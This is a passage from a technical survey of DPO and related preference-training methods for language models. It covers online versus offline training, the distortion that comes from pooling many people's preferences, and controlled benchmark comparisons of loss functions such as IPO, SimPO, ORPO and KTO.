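Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points and beat GRPO in three of the four columns. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, online DPO and GRPO again scored close together and ahead of offline DPO. Since all the DPO runs used the same loss and reward model, online DPO's gain must come from the fresh answers. This is good evidence that DPO's deficit comes more from stale data than from the lack of reinforcement learning.

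It is weaker evidence against a separate reward model, because online DPO also needs one, or some other judge that can score new answers during training. Online DPO gives up the original method's main convenience, its fixed dataset. Semi-online training recovers part of that convenience, because other machines can generate and score answers in parallel between updates, with little apparent loss of quality.

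Lanchantin and colleagues' results conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO still performed worse than PPO. Xu and colleagues generated new answers only between full rounds of training, which may explain some of the difference. The tasks, models and reinforcement learning methods also differed.

The size of the gains depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO improved on the starting model by 26 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge but only 7 when GPT-4o was. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the models trained on fresh samples learned to write them, so the team divided the reward by length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Online DPO on WildChat also cut the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%, but adding mathematics problems to the training mix prevented that loss.

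### Humanline: an explanation from human perception

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, offer a different account of why fresh samples help. Ethayarajh also led the work on KTO, which borrowed prospect theory's description of how people value gains and losses. The theory has a second part, about probability. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight and ordinary ones too little. If $a$ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as some level, people treat it as

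$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where γ, unrelated to SimPO's margin, is below 1 for most people. With γ at 0.6, a 1% chance of the best outcome counts as about 6%, and an 80% chance of a fairly good one counts as about 60%.

*Humanline* assumes that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce various answers, just as they misjudge probabilities in gambles. The outcome of the gamble is the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer. Under this assumption, a developer who wants to maximise the value people perceive should train on answers in the proportions people perceive. Samples from the current model come closer to those proportions than samples from a much weaker or stronger one, which would explain the advantage of online training. PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits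 the effect of a token once its probability has changed by more than a set factor. *Humanline* proves that clipping is a special case of the same distortion of probabilities.

If this is right, old answers should work as well as fresh ones when training corrects for perception. Liu and colleagues made two changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO. They reset the reference model to the trained model's previous version every few steps, and they clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so neither change can apply to them.

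They tested the two changes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with prompts from UltraFeedback. Other models had written the offline answers, and the same reward model ranked both the offline and online answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, the online versions of the three methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it took less than a sixth of the time. The changes barely improved online training, as the theory predicts.

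The old answers still had to resemble what the model might write. When the team trained on the quarter of the data that was least likely under the starting model, the results were significantly worse. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that answer pairs close to the starting model's own output work best.

These results support the method more than the psychology behind it. Nobody measured how people perceive a model's range of answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles may not carry over to text. A simpler possible explanation is that resetting the reference model brings each pair's margin back towards zero, so DPO keeps learning from pairs that would otherwise lose most of their weight. Most of the improvement came from these resets, and Xu and colleagues had already found that a moving reference model helped PPO. The changes also let GRPO use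 much older samples in mathematics, where a correct answer does not depend on perception.

### Where developers use DPO now

Several open models are trained with offline DPO and then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports what each stage contributed to the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following, from one run each.

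| Training stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed. In the released model, DPO accounted for most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 43.9% after SFT to 50.6% after DPO and 52.1% at the end. But DPO lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, by two points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 12.

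The purpose of the DPO stage has changed. Ettinger and colleagues write that developers had mainly used preference tuning to match human values and preferences, and that most of the recent projects to build reasoning models had left it out. They brought it back to improve reasoning. Their pairs contrast a large model's answer with a much smaller model's instead of recording a rater's choice.

The improvement depended on the contrast between the answers. In a test on a development version of the model, further SFT on the chosen answers alone reduced the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which inspired this approach, reports gains even when both answers come from weak models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4,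 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2% to 36.1%.

These gains are evidence against the strongest version of the case for fresh samples, because the model being trained wrote none of the answers. They do not show that fixed pairs are as good as fresh ones, and most of the benchmarks measure correctness rather than preference.

Pairs from only two models may also be a narrow source of preference data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares such pairs with a mixed preference dataset made for OLMo 2. The mixed data raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Five datasets, each from a single pair of models, raised it by an average of 0.55 points. The pairing used for OLMo 3's reasoning model added only 0.17. For its chat models, the OLMo 3 team supplemented this kind of data with pairs ranked by a language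 model and found that the two sources complemented each other.

The same recipe can also fail on a different kind of network. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, applied DPO with OLMo 3's reasoning pairs to a mixture-of-experts model made by the chip company AMD. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The cause appeared to be a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which had changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, this fell to 5%, and the team reports that DPO then made answers more helpful without harming reasoning. The DPO model was already strong in mathematics, so they used reinforcement learning only to improve instruction-following.

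## The case that pooled comparisons misstate what people want

Fresh samples help a model find answers that a judge scores highly, but they do not determine whose preferences the judge represents. RLHF, DPO and the DPO variants described so far pool judgements from many people and fit them as if one person had made them. Some researchers argue that a model could optimise those judgements perfectly and still serve people badly, because people want different things and a comparison does not record how strongly someone prefers one answer to the other.

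### A majority with little at stake

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model. Each user assigns every answer a value, or utility, between 0 and 1. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is the difference between two utilities multiplied by the sharpness, $s$, which measures how reliably users pick the answer they value more. (The paper calls it β, which is unrelated to DPO's β.) RLHF and DPO instead fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues describe these scores as the utility of a "mythical user", who may not resemble any real user.

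Suppose the sharpness is 20 and a prompt has two possible answers.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 88% |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | almost 0% |
| All users | 0.06 | 0.40 | 53% |

A wins about 53% of comparisons, although B's average utility is nearly seven times higher. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices can show only a little of that difference. The majority picks A 88% of the time, and the minority picks B 100% of the time.

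The hypothetical single user implied by the pooled comparisons slightly prefers answer A. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the optimal model under DPO at β = 0.1 writes A 76% of the time. Training would then lower average utility from 0.23 to 0.14.

More data would not help, because anonymous comparisons could not distinguish this population from one where every user valued A at 0.006 and B at 0. In that population, A would also win about 53% of comparisons, but it would be the right choice. With two answers, therefore, no method can reliably avoid the loss in this example. The example does not distinguish between the methods either, since RLHF, DPO and the alternative that Gölz and colleagues favour would all lean towards A.

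A sharpness of 20 is also extreme, because users would choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only about twice in a billion comparisons. Gölz and colleagues suggest that 1% of the time is more natural, which gives a sharpness of about 4.6. The majority in the example would then choose A only 61% of the time, A would win 37% of all comparisons, and every method would favour B. People who barely care choose almost at random, so some randomness in choices helps to show how much people care.

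### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measured the loss using distortion, a concept from social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A value of 1 means no loss. The best achievable model is held to the same limit on KL divergence from the reference model as the method is. The method also has unlimited comparisons, so small samples cannot explain the loss.

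With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

$$D = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about $s/2$ when $s$ is large. The proof relies on a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. At a sharpness of 20, suppose 9% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, and every comparison is in effect a coin flip. The special answer has ten times the average utility of any other, but a method could find it only by luck.

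| | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $s$ for large $s$, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $s$ |

At a sharpness of 4.6, $D$ is 2.34 and $D^2$ is 5.5. RLHF and DPO share a row because they have the same ideal model under the conditions assumed in the analysis. Their distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, as when a developer always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak one's.

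### Two voting rules

Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It searches for a model whose answers users prefer at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the KL limit. Such a model is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a model and win when users prefer their model's answer. Without the KL limit, the method is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can return a random mix of answers when no single answer beats all the others.

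The guarantee holds because the model with the highest average utility is one of the rivals, so the trained model wins at least half of its comparisons against it. Gölz and colleagues prove that a model can win at least half of its comparisons against a rival only if its average utility is at least $1/D$ of the rival's.

RLHF and DPO correspond to Borda voting, which scores an answer by how often it beats an alternative drawn from the dataset. An answer's score therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Without a KL limit, RLHF, DPO and IPO all train the model to give only the answer with the highest Borda score.

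A case with three answers, adapted from the proof of the exponential bound, shows how the two rules can diverge. The sharpness is 4.6.

| | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average utility | Wins against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose nearly every comparison in the dataset involves E, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, but the reference model is so unlikely to write E that training within the KL limit cannot make it common. The choice is then between C and D. RLHF and DPO score C and D by how often each beats E, so they favour D. Nash learning compares C and D directly and favours C, which beats D 68% of the time and has almost four times its average utility.

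The same problem affects some evaluations. Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, and Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could therefore have much lower average utility than another on the list.

### What DPO does with disagreement

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the answer DPO ranks highest can depend on how often each answer appears in the dataset. In one example, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, but raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first answer highest instead of the second, even with unlimited data.

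Another example concerns three equally common types of reader.

| Summary | Reader who wants length | Reader who wants brevity | Reader with a mild preference for medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

DPO favours the medium summary because it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But the medium summary has some value for every reader, while the short and long ones each have none for two-thirds of readers. DPO's choice is a mistake only if average reward is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues defend the average on mathematical grounds but accept that how much weight to give each person is a social and policy question. Gölz and colleagues likewise call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

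Shirali and colleagues tested how often the dataset would matter with real opinions by estimating the rewards that US political groups attach to the options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative changed the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than a quarter of the probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The ranking never changed in the other 80% of questions, and the test used survey options rather than a model's answers.

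### How much one person cares

Comparisons that don't record how strongly people prefer a response can be misleading even when everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models, one that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the developer might much prefer the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only wins and losses can always select the preferred model, because two developers could prefer the same response in every pair but differ on which prompts matter most.

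Whitfill and Slocum wanted to measure strength of preference on a scale where 5 means five times as much as 1, so they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. The team then trained models with a variant of DPO that uses the payment $w$ as a target:

$$\left(\beta\big[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\big] - w\right)^2$$

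This closely resembles IPO's loss, except that each pair has its own target instead of sharing one.

The most direct test used two simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the weight on each model. In 401 trials, the new loss gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO did so 83.3% of the time, so wins and losses were enough in most cases. But in the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the new loss favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

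The gains were smaller in ordinary training with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On unseen pairs, the two losses favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When pairs were weighted in proportion to the payments, the new loss scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. Both had low win rates on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, at 5.9% for the new loss and 3.8% for DPO.

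Offers of payment do not solve the problem of disagreement between people, because richer people can offer more and nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's figures by the standard deviation of those figures to put them on a common scale, but this also removes any sign that one person cares more overall than another. Their theory covers how a single developer sets priorities across prompts, not how to weigh a minority against a majority.

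### Whose views DPO-trained models reflect

According to the theory, pooled training can neglect some groups. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well models reproduce the values of people in 59 countries. They asked each model 160 questions from the World Values Survey, telling it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman aged 18 to 24 from a given country. They compared the model's answer probabilities with real respondents' answers for 2,420 groups, each defined by country and two other traits.

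Models generally matched people in richer countries more closely. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was asked in English to answer as a Jordanian and choose between freedom and security, it put all its probability on freedom. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security.

The team then trained five smaller models on HH-RLHF with DPO and with GRPO, using the original human labels in some runs and labels from a GPT model in others. Most of the models matched the survey no better after training, and in most cases the gap between countries stayed the same or widened. Compared with the GPT labels, human labels usually preserved accuracy better but did not consistently produce more even results across countries.

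These results count against the idea that preference training makes a model more representative by default, but they are weak evidence that pooling is the cause. There was little reason to expect HH-RLHF's chat comparisons to teach a model what Jordanians think about security. The study also did not compare pooled labels with labels separated by group, and answering a survey as a Jordanian would is different from satisfying a Jordanian user.

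*Aligning to What?* (2025) tested models for prejudice involving African American English and also found that DPO left existing biases largely in place. Post-training had little effect on them across different base models and preference data from HH-RLHF, SafeRLHF and OLMo.

When raters share a bias, however, DPO can learn it. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted biases in annotators' preferences between answers that end in a signature. The reference model used names from each group equally often, so any imbalance after training came from the preference data. DPO learned the bias in every model and setting, including tests with real annotators' biases about length and formatting. A modified loss removed most of the bias without moving the trained model further from the reference model.

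Direct evidence would come from asking different groups of users to judge models trained with and without DPO. The survey in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, from 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics, to evaluate 28 models, so research on this scale is possible. But the survey compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their preference training.

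### Worst cases and typical cases

The distortion bounds describe the worst possible population and dataset. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier study, is more favourable to RLHF. It analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before reinforcement learning. If both answers in every pair are independent samples from the reference model, distortion grows at most in proportion to sharpness. Nash learning's distortion grows at the same rate, though possibly with a smaller constant.

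The three-answer example violates this condition because E dominates the dataset and the reference model almost never produces it. The result gives developers another reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers, which Tang and colleagues found to work better in practice. The result does not apply directly to DPO, because DPO has no separate scores to clip.

Measured losses can also be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. At a sharpness of 4, Nash learning's highest group distortion was 1.27, while the worst-case bound for a whole population is 2.07. When the simulated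 choices always matched the ratings, the bound was infinite but the highest group distortion was 1.28. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among the answers a language model can write, and the experiment did not include RLHF or DPO.

A more basic objection is that distortion counts one person's 0.4 as four times another's 0.1, although nobody has a reliable way to compare satisfaction between people. Someone who rejects such comparisons may see A's 53% majority as a good enough reason to choose A.

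### Group labels and personalisation

Nash learning protects average utility across the population, but it can still leave a group worse off. In the coffee study, it raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. Its worst-group distortion was 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving a coffee at random.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that uses each user's group memberships and can give different groups different answers. It gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, even when groups overlap, and it reduced the worst-group figure to 1.08. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in it has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give that answer. An existing version of DPO also uses group labels, but it minimises the largest group loss, and Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group with a lower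 loss can still be far from its own best result.

The developer has to know people's groups both when collecting comparisons and when answering questions. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden groups and that raters would have to rank at least three answers. EM-DPO tries to infer the groups and train a model for each, but in the *BA-DPO* experiments it took five times as many training steps as any other method.

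A developer who wants one model for everyone can also use information about raters. Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons from the same person help to estimate how much people disagree, which allows a partial correction to DPO's loss. If every type of user judges every pair, DPO can find the model with the highest average reward by training only on the unanimous verdicts. In the summary example, the three readers would unanimously choose the long summary over the medium one 2.7 times as often as the reverse, correctly reflecting its higher average reward. But they would agree only about 9% of the time, so DPO would discard the other pairs. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of user, every loss of this kind that reliably finds the best model has to discard the disagreements.

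They tested the unanimous version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The unanimous version's rankings agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. These figures don't account for the extra labels it needed, because the team kept drawing simulated verdicts for each pair until all three users agreed. A separate reward model did much better in both conditions, at 93.9% and 89.6%.

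It may be more practical to train a reward model for each type of user, relabel the pairs using the models' average scores, and run DPO on the relabelled pairs. This uses all the data, but the developer has to train and store several reward models.

Personalising models might not reduce their general ability much. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), researchers trained separate DPO models on ratings from men and women, Black and white raters, and liberals and conservatives. One base model scored 40.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before this training, and the versions trained from it scored from 38.9% to 41.0%.

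A model could also adapt without further training. When Jian and colleagues put a group's real answers to three related survey questions in the prompt, most models matched that group more closely, and the differences between countries usually shrank. Shirali and colleagues caution that a single model may still be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

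## Do the methods differ when tested on equal terms?

Under each position described so far, some change to DPO's loss, settings or data should bring a model closer to what people want. The gains researchers report for their own methods are a poor test of this because of the uneven tuning described earlier. Four larger comparisons each tested many methods with the same starting model, data and scoring, and three also searched for good settings for each method. None of the four used human judges to evaluate the trained models.

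### Eight losses with the same tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). They did not include KTO, the best-known pointwise method. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, with up to four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total.

To treat ORPO like the other methods, the team split its single stage in two, running SFT first and then training on ORPO's preference term alone. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, this raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. (AlpacaEval 2 scores in this section are adjusted for answer length unless stated otherwise.) In the main experiment, adding and tuning a β, which the original ORPO lacks, gained another 3.5 points. The version of ORPO that matches DPO is therefore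 a two-stage method, which counts against the original argument for dropping the separate SFT stage.

The easiest test was summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each trained model with the dataset's reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the time. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT won 87.2%. The top seven figures each have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to tell those methods apart. Win rates this high also leave little room for the methods to differ.

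For a harder test, the team ran SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback. GPT models judged the answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Method | Type of loss | 3B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
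| ORPO, two-stage | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and only one puts the four best methods in the pairwise group. If the type of loss made no difference, the probability of this split would be 1 in 70, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can give with eight methods, however large the gap between the groups.

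The two groups were just as clearly separated with Mistral 7B, but the results were mixed with the 3-billion-parameter model. There, the pairwise group led clearly on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 without the length adjustment. With the adjustment, its average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was half a point (p = 0.057). On MT-Bench, with the model Kimi K2.5 as judge, the two groups scored almost the same (p = 0.44).

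Differences among the pairwise methods are small or inconsistent. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four losses scored within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. On Mistral 7B, IPO led SimPO by 24.5% to 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO led by 22.3% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard. SimPO was also tuned more extensively in that comparison, over seven values of γ.

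The starting model matters too. When it was trained on only 1–5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did best, perhaps because their reference model keeps training steadier. At 3%, even ASFT beat SimPO and ORPO. With about 10% of the data, every method came within 5% of the score it reached with the full dataset.

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics problems to avoid relying on a judge. At 7 billion parameters, the results for pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped. At 14 billion, models trained with pairwise losses solved 31.5–32.8% of problems on average across six test sets, and those trained with pointwise losses solved 30.8–31.0%. The difference between the two groups therefore does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge, although it is small on mathematics.

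### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

The team's explanation rests on the prompt-specific shifts in scores described earlier. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt scores of 1 and −1, and the answers to another prompt scores of 3 and 1. The gap is 2 in both cases, so with β at 1 DPO's loss is 0.13 for each prompt. ASFT's loss adds up a separate term for each answer:

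$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(y_r)\big)$$

The pointwise loss is 0.63 for the first prompt and 1.36 for the second. Training can reduce the second loss to 0.63 by lowering both scores by 2, which doesn't change the ranking. A pointwise loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity to correct such shifts.

If this is right, the type of loss should matter most for tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to correct the shifts and still learn the ranking. On a very hard one, it has too little capacity even to correct the shifts, so both types of loss do about equally badly.

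To test the idea, the team trained tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers. When the data contained no shifts, all the losses were equally accurate. The team then added 0.9 to both numbers in a pair for half of the prompts. With this change, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate in networks with three hidden units, but not in networks with more than four. Results from the 8-billion-parameter language models also fit the theory, because differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training.

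The theory is weakest in how it applies to the main results. It counts Reddit summaries as easy and UltraFeedback as very hard for the smaller model, but nobody measured the difficulty of either task independently. Predicting where the gap would appear for a new model and dataset would be a stronger test. The mathematics also covers only training on fixed pairs. The paper leaves open whether removing the shifts could be useful in itself.

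KTO uses the same reference point for every prompt in a batch, so it cannot cancel a shift that affects only one prompt. If this explanation is right, KTO should have the same disadvantage, which would be consistent with it scoring below DPO in the SimPO study.

### Seventeen methods on a small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, used many more training runs but had a less clear result. It compared seventeen methods on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, trying three values for each of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each method's best version with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

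The methods included several forms of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward. A common version first subtracts the expected reward, called the "baseline". Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. The table gives win rates against the SFT model for eight of the methods.

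| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues say IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N consistently perform best. The figures support this for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE. IPO matched DPO on summaries but did no better than the SFT model on HH-RLHF, so its place in the top group depends on one task.

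Their version of DPO is online, so its good performance against reinforcement learning agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' results but gives little evidence of how DPO would have done with a fixed dataset.

The judge is a larger problem. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model whose answers were always better would win only 70% of comparisons, and a true gap of 10 points between two methods would appear as a gap of 4. GRPO's 75% is above that ceiling. Chance could explain some of the excess, since the standard error is about 3 points. The judge might also have been more accurate on these answers than on the ones used to measure its accuracy, or it might have favoured the same kinds of answers as the reward model used in training, which was also a Gemma model. Such an overlap would favour whichever method exploited the reward model most effectively.

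With 200 prompts, a gap of less than about 9 points between two methods could plausibly be due to chance, so the ranking is more reliable for separating broad groups than for ordering individual methods. Most methods also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, which suggests that some would have done better at a lower one.

### Twenty variants, and SimPO's reversal

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reaches the most sceptical conclusion about new losses. Li trained Qwen 2.5 chat models on pairs of their own solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The score was the share of 1,319 test problems for which a model gave the correct final answer in the required format, so it measures accuracy rather than preference.

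The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 losses, with five runs of each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven of the other 19 losses had a higher average, led by ORPO with 53.9%. Because 19 comparisons give many chances for a lucky result, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. ORPO's lead had a p-value of 0.013, so it was not significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

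Li's experiment is too small to support the conclusion that changing the loss brings negligible gains. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points from run to run. If another loss varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A real improvement would then have to be nearly 8 points to be detected 80% of the time at the corrected significance threshold. Li puts this minimum at one point, which is less than one standard error. The results are compatible with several losses being a few points better than DPO, but they do not show that any of them is.

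A software fault adds to the uncertainty, because runs that should have seen the data in different random orders saw it in the same order. After finding the fault, Li repeated the runs for five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, and the ranking held. Li did not repeat the 7-billion runs, so the figures at that size amount to one run per method.

Those are the figures behind the study's most striking claim, a reversal of the ranking as models grow. SimPO was the worst preference method at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% against DPO's 49.1% in the repeated runs. At 3 billion it fell below the untrained chat model. At 7 billion it came first. But the order depends on how strictly the scoring software looks for the answer:

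| Method (7B model) | Answer in the required format | Flexible search for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With the flexible search, DPO leads and SimPO drops to fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. The reversal is therefore not good evidence that SimPO makes larger models better at mathematics.

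SimPO's settings probably explain its poor results on the smaller models. Li writes that the variants ran at their published defaults, but the appendix lists SimPO with β at 0.1, DPO's usual value, and γ at 0.5. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best settings, SimPO did best with β between 0.5 and 2 on summaries and chat, and at 20 on mathematics.

The two settings, β and γ, also have to suit each other. SimPO's loss sets γ/β as the target for how far the chosen answer's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues recommend a ratio of about 0.5, which makes a typical token in the chosen answer 1.65 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Li's settings give a ratio of 5, which makes it 148 times as likely. Almost no pair will reach that target, so training keeps giving all of them nearly equal weight. When the gap in average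 log-probability grows from 0 to 1, the weight on a pair falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 under Li's settings. With β at 2 and γ at 1, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.27, so training would focus more on pairs the model still gets wrong.

SimPO's sensitivity to these two settings is a drawback for developers. *ξ-DPO* proposes replacing them with a single setting, calculated before training from the distribution of reward gaps. But a poor result with unsuitable settings doesn't show that the loss itself is bad.

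The closest independent check shows no sign of a reversal. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with each method, and the SimPO version solved 78.9% of the GSM8K problems while the DPO version solved 83.0%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 85.9% and 87.3%. They started from base models and used different training pairs, so this is not an exact replication.

Another of Li's findings is more persuasive. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only about half a point apart on both the harder problems in the MATH benchmark and the average of three tests of general reasoning. A large difference on the task used for training may therefore nearly disappear on other tasks. SimPO's settings widen the GSM8K gap, but the near-ties on the other tests do not depend on them.

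Li also ranks model size far above the choice of loss, with effects of about 50 points and one point respectively. Most of the 50-point gap existed before any of this training, when the smallest chat model solved 19.6% of the problems and the largest solved 75.8%. The best preference method added 10 points to the largest model's score.

### Combining the improvements

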